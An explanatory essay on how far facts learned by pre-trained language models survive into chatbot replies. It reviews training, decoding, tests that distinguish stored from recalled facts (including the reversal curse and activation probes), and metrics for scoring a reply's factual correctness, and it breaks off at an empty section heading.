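# Whether a pre-trained language model's knowledge carries over into correct chatbot replies

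## Pre-trained models and the chatbots made from them

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most chatbots in use today, including ChatGPT, run on a language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text. Developers first train the network on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, to produce a pre-trained language model. They then train it further to reply in conversation, which makes it a dialogue model, and build the chatbot on that. Most of the facts a chatbot can state without looking anything up come from the first stage of training. Users interact only with the dialogue model, which can misstate a fact that the pre-trained model had learned correctly.

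The rock band Oasis played their first gig in August 1991 at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to show why a chatbot's wrong answer is hard to interpret. A chatbot asked where Oasis first played might reply, fluently but wrongly, that it was the Haçienda, another Manchester club of those years. There are at least four ways this error could have come about.

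The model may never have stored the fact, in which case rewording the question won't help. The training text may have mentioned the gig too rarely or not at all, or the network may have been too small to retain something so minor.

A model may also have stored a fact but fail to recall it. Calderon and colleagues describe a model that can answer where Oasis played their first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Both questions rely on the same fact, but the second reverses the direction. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse.

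A model can also correctly answer a standalone question about where Oasis played their first gig, then name the wrong venue in conversation. If a user asks for a long history of the band, the model might write in the fourth paragraph that the first gig was at King Tut's Wah Wah Hut, the Glasgow club where the co-owner of a record label spotted Oasis in 1993. Or if the user mentions the Haçienda early on, the model might say six turns later that the band debuted there.

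Lastly, the model may guess when it lacks the fact. This overlaps with the case where the fact was never stored, but it is a separate failing, because the model could have replied "I don't know" instead. A well-known club in the band's home city is what a good guess would look like.

Users can't tell these failures apart, and a test that only counts right and wrong answers doesn't distinguish them either. Calderon and colleagues argue, however, that missing facts call for bigger models or broader training text, while recall failures call for changes to the training that follows pre-training. It isn't clear that either remedy stops a model from guessing.

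### How a model learns text, and then conversation

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given some text, the network assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training runs the network on real text and penalises it for giving the actual next token a low probability. If the text runs "Oasis played their first gig at the" and continues with "Boardwalk", the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to "Boardwalk" (treating the name as one token for simplicity). A probability of 1% gives a penalty of 4.6, and a probability of 60% gives a penalty of 0.5. After each batch of text, the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to reduce the penalty. The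 largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights.

The model stores the gig only in the sense that its weights make "Boardwalk" likely after certain strings of words. They may or may not make it likely after others, and there is no separate entry for Oasis. Weights are also known as parameters, so researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for the facts a model can produce from its weights alone. The penalty also doesn't depend on whether a prediction is true. If most web pages gave the Haçienda as the venue, the model would be penalized less for predicting "Haçienda".

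A pre-trained language model continues documents, which differ somewhat from conversations. In *Are Pre-trained Language Models Knowledgeable to Ground Open Domain Dialogues?*, Zhao, Wu and Xu (2020) gave GPT-2 the opening turns of conversations about Wikipedia topics. Its replies averaged 402 tokens, much longer than a typical chat turn, and were generally ungrammatical when cut short.

Fine-tuning deals with this. It means further training of a pre-trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case dialogues. The method can be very plain. To make DialoGPT, a Microsoft dialogue model, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, joined all the turns of an exchange into one long text and carried on with next-token prediction. Call the conversation so far $S$, made up of tokens $x_1$ to $x_m$, and the reply $T$, made up of tokens $x_{m+1}$ to $x_N$. The probability of the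 reply is then

$$p(T \mid S) = \prod_{n=m+1}^{N} p(x_n \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1}),$$

that is, the probability of each token given everything before it, all multiplied together. Training pushes this product up for replies that people actually wrote.

Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the facts, though developers usually keep the changes small. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned Facebook's BlenderBot with a learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment) at least eleven times lower than in the first stage of training. Still, nothing in the procedure checks that the model produces "Boardwalk" as readily as it did before.

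Present-day chatbots go through two more kinds of training. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on a wide mix of requests, each paired with a good response, so that the model carries out a request instead of continuing the text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies and choose the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and the developers then adjust the dialogue model's weights so that its replies get higher scores from the reward model. This process favors true replies only to the extent that the raters prefer them, and a rater who has never heard of the Boardwalk may well prefer a confident but wrong paragraph about the Haçienda.

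### How a model picks its words

The network outputs probabilities, and a step called decoding turns them into a reply. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer, the Boardwalk, a probability of 50%, the Haçienda 30% and King Tut's 20%. Greedy decoding names the Boardwalk every time. Sampling produces a wrong answer in half of all conversations, and a user who receives one cannot tell that the model gave the right answer the highest probability. But if the Haçienda has 45% and the Boardwalk 40%, greedy decoding is wrong every time, while sampling is right in two conversations out of five. It is not obvious whether this second model "has" the fact, and researchers have answered such questions differently.

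A setting called temperature makes sampling more or less adventurous. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, which introduced Google's chatbot Meena, give the formula. The network first produces a raw score $z_i$ for each token $i$, and the temperature $T$ divides the scores before they become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

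At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay the same. In the 50/30/20 example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the Boardwalk's probability to 66%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 42%. Adiwardana and colleagues observed that high temperatures favour rarer tokens, such as the names of relevant people and things, at the risk of favouring wrong ones. Low temperatures favour safe, common words.

Researchers sample mainly because the most probable reply tends to be dull. Adiwardana and colleagues asked Meena why it liked the ocean and decoded with beam search, a relative of greedy decoding that keeps several promising partial replies going at once. The replies were nearly identical, along the lines of "I don't like the ocean, I love it." One sampled reply, which described a move to Hawaii and a degree in marine biology, was much livelier but false, since Meena had never moved to Hawaii. Roller and colleagues,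 however, found that beam search worked well once they forced replies to a minimum length. Some researchers choose the method to suit the purpose. In *PANGU-BOT*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2022), who built a Chinese dialogue model at Huawei, sampled when they judged its conversation and decoded greedily when they tested its factual knowledge, so that chance would not affect the answers.

All of this concerns closed-book answering, where the model relies only on its weights. In the alternative, retrieval, a search component finds relevant documents and gives them to the model before it replies. Roller and colleagues built a version of BlenderBot that worked this way. It searched a copy of Wikipedia, ranked the candidate sentences and passed the best one to the model that wrote the reply. A separate classifier decided at each turn whether to search. The researchers added retrieval because they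 took it as known that models without it "hallucinate knowledge", meaning they make plausible but false statements. Many current chatbots search the web for the same reason. This mostly helps users but makes it harder to test what the weights hold. If a chatbot names the Boardwalk after reading a page about it, the answer may have come from the page.

### How dialogue models came to start from general text

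The first neural dialogue models were trained only on conversations. *EVA* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2021) traces them to 2015, when researchers trained networks to map a message directly to a response. DialoGPT's developers instead started from GPT-2 and trained it further on 147 million exchanges from the discussion site Reddit, though they also tried versions that did not start from GPT-2. Several later models were still trained on conversations from the start. Meena, released a few months after DialoGPT, was trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation. BlenderBot was trained on 1.5 billion Reddit comments and then on small sets of dialogues by paid crowdworkers, and Tsinghua University's EVA on 1.4 billion pairs of messages and responses from Chinese social media. Confusingly, papers on these systems also call training on conversations "pre-training". *PLATO-XL* (Bao, He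 and colleagues, 2021), which presents an 11-billion-parameter Baidu model also trained on social media, makes the distinction explicit by noting that DialoGPT, unlike Meena, was built on a general language model.

Google's LaMDA, from 2022, had 137 billion parameters and was trained on ordinary web text as well as dialogue. The same year, Meta (formerly Facebook) switched its chatbot to a general model. The two larger versions in *BlenderBot 3* (2022) start from OPT, an openly available language model with up to 175 billion parameters, trained on Reddit discussions and much other text. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it made by applying instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback to a general pre-trained model. Chatbots have since been built in much the same order, with training on general text before training on conversation. Later models such as GPT-5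 and Gemini 3 can also generate text before the final answer, which is known as thinking.

Starting from a general model was appealing partly because it saved resources and partly because conversations leave out many facts. Conversational text is plentiful. Meena's training set was 341 gigabytes, compared with 40 gigabytes of web text for GPT-2. But clean, informative conversation is harder to find. Zhou and colleagues complain of advertisements, hate speech, profanity and slang in social media text, and Zhang and colleagues of abbreviations and errors. Much of the rest is chit-chat, which seldom includes facts such as where a band played its first gig.

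Cleaning the data may even have made it less informative. Zhou and colleagues deleted every dialogue that contained a word from a long blocklist, which included personal names and specialist terms such as those for rare viruses and compounds. The training data for DialoGPT, Meena and BlenderBot excluded messages with web links, which presumably removed some comments that cited a source. Crowdworkers can write better dialogues, but slowly. Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which one speaker could consult Wikipedia, is useful for teaching a model how to discuss a subject, but its 194,000 utterances on 1,250 topics are far too few to teach the subjects themselves.

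Mi and colleagues argued most directly for building chatbots from pre-trained language models. In their view, these models had already absorbed a great deal of knowledge, and training a dialogue model from scratch discarded it, then used ever more data and computing power to try to make up for the loss. They wrote as though every earlier dialogue model had been trained from scratch, which is not true of DialoGPT but is true of EVA and PLATO-XL. Their own model used about 100 million utterances of dialogue, less than a tenth of what those two had used.

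### What it would mean for knowledge to carry over

Inheriting the weights does not guarantee inheriting the facts in a usable form. Zhao and colleagues posed an early version of the problem when they asked whether the knowledge in a pre-trained model's parameters is enough for an informed conversation, with no outside source. A more exact version is this: given what the pre-trained model holds, how much does the dialogue model state correctly? As a fraction,

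$$\text{carry-over} = \frac{\text{facts the pre-trained model holds and the dialogue model states correctly}}{\text{facts the pre-trained model holds}}.$$

One chatbot can be more accurate than another even if a smaller share of its pre-trained model's knowledge carries over. For example, one pre-trained model might hold 90 of the 100 facts on a test, and the chatbot made from it might state 60 of those correctly. Another might hold 60, and its chatbot might state 54. If neither chatbot gets anything else right, the first is more accurate, 60 to 54, but it fails to state a third of the facts its pre-trained model held, compared with a tenth for the second.

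The numerator is fairly easy to measure, at least for short questions. The denominator is harder because it depends on what counts as holding a fact and requires access to the pre-trained model, which the companies behind the leading chatbots rarely give. Calderon and colleagues get around this by testing the finished models for both storage and recall. The method works on any chatbot, but if dialogue training had completely erased the fact about the Boardwalk, it would look as though the model had never stored it.

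## What it means for a language model to know a fact

To measure carry-over, researchers must count the facts a pre-trained model knows, and they have done so in at least four ways. They may check the model's top answer, its performance under easier and harder conditions, whether it scores right answers above wrong ones, or whether the right answer appears at least once in many tries. These tests can give different results for the same model. The previous section described a model that, when asked where Oasis first played, gives the Haçienda a probability of 45% and the Boardwalk, the right answer, 40%. Suppose it gives King Tut's the remaining 15%. Its top answer is wrong, and it scores the Boardwalk above King Tut's but below the Haçienda. In ten sampled answers, it has a more than 99% chance of naming the Boardwalk at least once.

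### The single best answer

In the oldest of these tests, from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues defined a pre-trained model as knowing a fact if it could correctly complete a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___". They wrote one template by hand for each relation, inserted each fact's subject, and had each model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the blank. An answer was correct only if the right word ranked first. The best model, Google's BERT-large, has 340 million parameters and was trained to restore hidden words in Wikipedia articles and books. It averaged 32.3% on about 34,000 facts from the database Wikidata, and reached 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as countries and their capitals.

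Some of those successes are less impressive than they look. Always giving the most common answers for each relation would have scored 22.0%, and BERT-large got credit for locating the London Jazz Festival, whose name contains the answer. Petroni and colleagues conceded that BERT might only have learned which names tend to occur together. Other researchers later made a harder version of the test by removing the easy items, and *CoLAKE* (2020) describes this version as more "factual". *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) added misleading words to prompts, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", which could lead a model to answer "talk".

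The test can also miss facts. BERT-large gave Rome and Florence each a probability of about 17% as the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti. Rome's was slightly higher, so by this definition BERT-large did not know that Conti was born in Florence. A different template might have put Florence first, and Petroni and colleagues argued on these grounds that their scores were a lower bound on what the models knew. The scores are a lower bound only if lucky guesses are rare, and the 22% baseline suggests that they weren't.

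Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, tested T5 on ordinary questions. T5 is a Google model that had learned to restore missing stretches of web text. They fine-tuned it on questions and answers, then asked it new questions closed-book, meaning with no text to consult. The largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, answered 50.1% of a set of quiz questions correctly, and the smallest, with 220 million, answered 29.1%. When the researchers checked 150 answers marked wrong on another set of questions, they judged only 62% to be really wrong, so the marking was harsh.

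Even a real error does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the fact. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) tested a model called BART and found that it had trouble both remembering details from a text and answering questions about the details it had remembered.

### Storing a fact and recalling it

Calderon and colleagues turned that distinction into two tests. The storage test makes the task as easy as possible by giving the model the Wikipedia passage that leads up to the fact, cut off just before the answer. For Oasis, this might be the opening of an article about the band, ending with "played their first gig at the". The model then either continues the text or answers a question placed after it. In the knowledge test, the model answers four questions without the passage. Two are direct, in different wordings ("At which club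 did Oasis play their first gig?"), and two are reversed ("Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?").

Each prompt goes to the model eight times at a temperature of 1, and another language model marks the replies. If $c_q$ of the replies to question $q$ are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}.$$

Replies that are right but too vague, such as "in Manchester", don't count either way, and nor do replies that make no attempt at an answer. A model *encodes* a fact $f$ if at least one of the two storage prompts, $\mathcal{E}_f$, earns a grade above one half. It *knows* the fact if all four questions, $Q_f$, do:

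$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists\, q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f:\ \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

With invented numbers, the Boardwalk might come out like this:

| Prompt | Correct | Incorrect | Not counted | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the Wikipedia passage | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Passage followed by a question | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Direct question | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
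| Direct question, reworded | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Reversed question | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Reversed question, reworded | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |

The first row is enough for the model to count as encoding the fact, but the model does not count as knowing it because both reversed questions fail, the second by a single reply. The researchers then repeat the four questions with thinking switched on. If all four pass, the fact's profile is "recall with thinking", and if not, it is "recall failure". Of the three other profiles, "direct recall" covers facts that the model encodes and knows without thinking, and "encoding failure" covers facts that it neither encodes nor knows. In the third, "inference without encoding", the model fails the storage test but passes all four questions with thinking, perhaps by working out the answer from other facts.

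To apply these definitions, Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts with ten questions each: the six kinds of prompt above and a multiple-choice version of each knowledge question. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick out facts from a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia pages, write the questions and, with Google Search, remove any that had more than one possible answer. They removed another 43 facts by hand. They then tested 13 models, with and without thinking, and collected about 4.5 million replies. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for six of the models.

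| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

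GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them, and with thinking they still failed to recall 11–12%. Size improved encoding much more than recall. Between the smallest and the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%, because a larger model has more encoded facts that it can fail to recall. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-4.1 encoded as many facts as GPT-5 and, with thinking off, recalled slightly more of them.

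Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A fact needs one pass out of two to count as encoded, and four out of four to count as known. A model that passed every prompt with a probability of 90%, independently, would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%, which is close to the real figures. The passes aren't actually independent, though, and wording hardly matters. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical comparisons. The direction of the question does matter. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 passed both direct questions on 82.9%, both reversed questions on 74% and all four on about 65%. On direct questions alone, GPT-5 would still fail on a substantial 17% of its encoded facts, about half its failure rate under the full definition.

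A more basic worry is that the Wikipedia passage helps the model guess. A hundred words about a Manchester band narrow down the likely clubs considerably, and a model that had never stored the gig might still come up with the Boardwalk. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing answers that were hard to guess and by switching off thinking in the storage test, so that the model couldn't reason its way to them. They also raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99 and found that the leading models still encoded nearly everything, but a model can make the same good guess eight times in a row. The small models' results are better evidence against guessing. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts from the same passages, so fluency alone isn't enough to guess most of the answers. A large model is presumably a better guesser, though, and none of these checks rules out that this explains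 some of its higher score.

The 95–98% figure is probably close to a best case because the study used Wikipedia, which developers value as training text and many other sites copy. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for other sources. They probably could not have avoided this problem, because the storage test works only if researchers can guess what the training text looked like. Suppose a fan once posted the set list from the Boardwalk on a forum. Researchers would not know what passage to give the model, so its failure to produce the songs would be weak evidence that it had not stored them.

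### Rare facts and reversed questions

Even within Wikipedia, some stored facts are much harder to recall than others. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages in their study with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but without thinking it recalled only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded, against 84.6% of the popular ones. Large models now seem to get obscure facts wrong mostly because they fail to recall them, at least if page views are a fair guide to how often a fact appears in training text. Researchers had usually blamed such errors on a lack of capacity, meaning that the model had never stored the facts, and that still looks right for small models.

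*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model that learns a fact in one order can recall it in the other. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on sets of 30 invented facts, with 30 wordings of each fact. In one set the description always came before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". GPT-3 was right 96.7% of the time when the question gave the description and asked for the name, but 0.1% of the time when it gave the name and asked for the description. In another set, where the name came first, the researchers also checked the probabilities and found that, given the description, GPT-3 assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models and more training data made no difference.

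GPT-4 had a milder form of the problem with real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though Berglund and colleagues counted one right answer in ten tries as a success. For example, it gave Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. The researchers suspected that GPT-4's later training had made it less likely to answer questions about private individuals, so they also tested Meta's Llama-1 models, which had only been pre-trained. These were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity, so the asymmetry can arise before any training for conversation.

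The reversal curse seems to depend on how a model is pre-trained. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), Llama, which learned by next-token prediction, scored 0% on a reversal task, while GLM, which had a different training objective, scored about 80%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by training models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact in the reversed text.

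On WikiProfile's multiple-choice questions, the reversal curse nearly disappears. Nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Luck can't explain this, because random guessing among four options would pass only about 3% of the time. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

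That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the results on invented facts. If GPT-3 had learned any backward link, the correct name should have become at least slightly more likely than a random one. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning gave GPT-3 each invented fact in only one order, while a large body of text may contain a real fact in both. Another is that multiple choice doesn't test the backward link, because once "Oasis" is among the options, the forward link from Oasis to the Boardwalk may be enough to identify it. Either way, users rarely give a chatbot four options, so its ability to recognise the answer is a poor guide to what it will write.

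### Scoring right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, start from the scores that a model gives to possible answers, whether or not it would ever write them. For a question $q$, take every pair made up of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong one $\tilde{a}$, and call the set of pairs $\Omega$. Let $S$ be some way of using the model to score an answer. The model's knowledge is then the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

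$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\big].$$

Each term in the sum is 1 if the correct answer scores higher than the incorrect one and 0 otherwise. The 45/40/15 example has two pairs. The Boardwalk scores higher than King Tut's but lower than the Haçienda, so $K_q$ is one half. If the Boardwalk scored lowest, $K_q$ would be zero. A test that checks only the top-scoring answer treats these two cases alike. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, though Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording in their experiments to save computing power.

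The result depends on $S$. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or of replying "correct" when asked to check it. An internal score can also use activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses these activations to estimate whether an answer is correct. If the probe ranks answers better than any external score by a statistically significant margin, the model has hidden knowledge.

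One test question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Google's Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones form eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma's output probability ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, asking Gemma to check each answer did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight. But the probe gave its top choice, "Volvo Buses", only a 47% chance of being correct, so it rated none of the answers more likely right than wrong.

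The study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess and have one clear answer. The models were small instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one from the database when it was missing, which happened for 64% of questions. The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of fact. The average gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These figures are relative improvements over the best external score, not the share of a model's knowledge that is hidden. If the best external score ordered half of the pairs correctly, a 40% gap would mean that the probe ordered 70% of them correctly.

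For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries. The figure was 7.2% on a stricter count, which also required that the model had produced no other correct wording and had given the answer a probability below 1%.

The probe might have learned the facts from its own training data, so Gekhman and colleagues kept the test questions out of that data. They also removed training questions about people who appeared as answers in the test, because a question about one spouse could reveal the answer to a test question about the other. They trained the probe only on questions that the model already answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one to the same question, so that the probe would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones rather than detect whether the model could answer the question.

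These precautions are good but leave one gap. In training, the right answers were the model's own best answers, while the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which tends to produce odd text. The probe may therefore have learned in part to prefer cleanly worded answers, which would include the correct answers the researchers added from the database.

Earlier work had already raised the question of what such probes detect. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was right. The probes worked best on the activations at the answer, such as the word "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. With quiz questions and an instruction-tuned Mistral model, the probe scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 85% of the time, compared with 75% for the best method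 based on outputs. But probes trained on one kind of task seldom beat output probabilities on another, unless the two tasks called for similar skills, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have no single internal signal for truth.

Spotting an error also doesn't require knowing the right answer. It may be enough that the activations reflect an unfamiliar subject. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) similarly found that a small model of Classical Chinese gave invented history a lower probability than real history without expressing any more doubt about it. The definition in *Inside-Out* is an improvement because it compares answers to the same question, which largely avoids this problem by keeping the subject equally familiar for all of them.

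Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge may simply be encoded facts that the model would state if the prompt resembled the training text more closely. A simple test would be to give Gemma a Wikipedia passage about the Volvo B58, cut off before the manufacturer's name. If they are right, Gemma should continue with "Volvo Buses".

### Getting the answer at least once

By the loosest test, a model knows a fact if the right answer appears anywhere in a batch of samples. This is somewhat reasonable, because a model that names the Boardwalk in three tries out of ten plainly has some information about the gig. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and sorted the results into types. In some, the model nearly always gave the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. In others, a right and a wrong answer were about equally common, or there were more than ten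 different answers. When the researchers let the probe choose among the 30, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some of these groups. So a rare correct answer can be more than a fluke, since the probe can use the model's activations to distinguish it from the other answers.

With enough samples, though, a model can pass the test by guessing. Suppose a model has learned only that Oasis came from Manchester, and picks at random from 50 clubs in the region. It has an 18% chance of naming the Boardwalk at least once in ten tries, and is practically certain to name it in 1,000. In the experiments of Gekhman and colleagues, the 1,000 samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of questions, more than double the 21.2% that the models got right with greedy decoding. Yet choosing the answer that the probe scored highest among the 1,000 gave an accuracy of only 23.7%. The researchers suspect that many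 of the other correct answers were guesses.

Repeated sampling also misses facts that the probe could identify but the model never wrote. When Gekhman and colleagues always included the correct answer among the candidates, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%. The test is therefore too strict as well as too generous, and taking more samples makes it even more generous.

### Which definition a claim about carry-over needs

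Measuring carry-over requires a test that works on both the pre-trained model and the dialogue model. Closed-book questions can underestimate what the pre-trained model knows. If asked where Oasis first played, it might continue with three more quiz questions, because that is what often follows a question on a web page. It would then score poorly even if it knew the answer, and dialogue training would appear to have added knowledge. Counting a fact as known if any of 1,000 samples is correct overestimates the pre-trained model's knowledge by including lucky guesses, which the dialogue model then appears to have lost.

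Calderon and colleagues' storage test suits the purpose best. A pre-trained model can continue the Wikipedia passage, which is what it learned to do. A dialogue model may continue it sensibly without mentioning the club, so the researchers added a version that ends in a question. Both versions can be run before and after dialogue training. If the pre-trained model names the Boardwalk and the dialogue model no longer does, even when given the passage, the training has damaged the stored fact or at least made it much harder to retrieve. If both models pass the storage test but the dialogue model fails on a plain question, the fact is still stored but the dialogue model fails to recall it.

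Even then, dialogue training may not be the cause. The pre-trained model might also have failed if researchers had given it the plain question as a sentence to complete, such as "The club where Oasis played their first gig was the ___". The Llama-1 models already had trouble with reversed facts, and a study that tested the pre-trained model only with the easy passage and the dialogue model only with hard questions would count that trouble as a loss. By this method, GPT-5 would seem to have lost a third of its facts in training, only because the researchers had switched from a lenient test to a strict one.

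The same caution applies to hidden knowledge, because the models in *Inside-Out* were all instruction-tuned. The 40% gap could have come from instruction tuning or existed before it. Orgad and colleagues also tested the pre-trained versions of their two models and found that activations predicted the type of error about equally well before and after instruction tuning. This suggests that at least some of the mismatch between a model's activations and its answers comes from pre-training. Running the pairwise test on the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of an open model such as Llama would settle the question.

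## What makes a chatbot's reply factually correct, and how it is scored

The numerator of the carry-over fraction is the number of facts that a dialogue model states correctly. Correctness is easy to judge when the whole reply is a short answer such as "the Boardwalk". But chatbots often add other claims, hedge, or answer a slightly different question, so researchers have to decide how to score such replies before they can count the correct ones.

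### Five qualities of a reply

A reply is fluent if it reads as natural and grammatical, relevant if it addresses what the user asked, and informative if it contains specific facts. It is faithful if the documents given to the model support it, and it has knowledge correctness if its facts are true. Suppose a user asks where Oasis played their first gig, and a search component has given the model a fan page that wrongly names King Tut's in Glasgow. Each of these invented replies meets some of the criteria and fails others.

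| Reply | Fluent | Relevant | Informative | Faithful | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They played it at the Haçienda." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "At Boardwalk first the gig Oasis did plays." | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Their second album came out in October 1995." | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| "They played it at King Tut's." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "It was somewhere in Britain." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

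In the fourth row, the model's reply was faithful to the page but gave the user the wrong venue. If the model had ignored the page and named the Boardwalk from memory, its reply would have been correct but unfaithful. Whether knowledge carries over is a question of correctness, because faithfulness depends on the page and not on the knowledge stored in the model's weights.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-2 and DialoGPT on conversations about Wikipedia topics and had four people judge fluency and correctness separately. On topics that also appeared in the fine-tuning data, a fine-tuned GPT-2 wrote fluent replies 96.8% of the time and correct ones 47.6% of the time. DialoGPT, without that fine-tuning, scored 94.0% and 21.0%. Fluency is therefore a poor guide to correctness. The correctness scores are also somewhat misleading, because a reply with no facts in it counted as not correct, and only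 33.2% of DialoGPT's replies contained any, compared with 77.4% of GPT-2's. Among replies that did state facts, the two models were correct about equally often (63% for DialoGPT and 61% for GPT-2), so GPT-2 scored higher because it stated facts more often.

### Why counting shared words fails

Human judges are slow, so researchers have often scored replies by the words they share with a reference answer. The usual measure is unigram F1, a unigram being a single word. Precision $P$ is the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference, recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply, and

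$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

For the question "What is the longest river in Asia?", the reference answer is "the Yangtze River". The false reply "the Yellow River" shares two of its three words with the reference, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. The true reply "It is the Yangtze River, which flows to the East China Sea" contains all three reference words, but its F1 is only 0.40 because they make up a quarter of its twelve words. Some scoring programs ignore "the", which lowers the F1 scores to 0.50 and 0.33, but the false reply still scores higher.

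The measure also ignores word order. In *Q²*, Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021) collected replies from dialogue models that had a Wikipedia sentence to work from. One sentence said that Italian cuisine had influenced French cuisine, and the model's reply said the reverse. By the formula above, that reply has an F1 of 0.86. The measure is somewhat informative when averaged over many replies. For one of the two models, replies that agreed with their source had an average overlap of 0.43 with it, compared with 0.30 for replies that didn't. But the measure can rank models wrongly. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a fine-tuned DialoGPT scored higher than the fine-tuned GPT-2 on unigram F1, 19.0 to 14.4, while the human judges found GPT-2 correct more often.

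Honovich and colleagues instead turn the reply into questions. One program picks out names and noun phrases, such as "coffee" in "coffee is very acidic", and writes a question that each would answer ("What is very acidic?"). Another program answers the question from the source text, and a third compares the two answers. With a simple cut-off, this method correctly classified 77.3% of replies as consistent or inconsistent with the source. It tests only faithfulness to the source, so it would pass the King Tut reply.

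### Short answers and borderline cases

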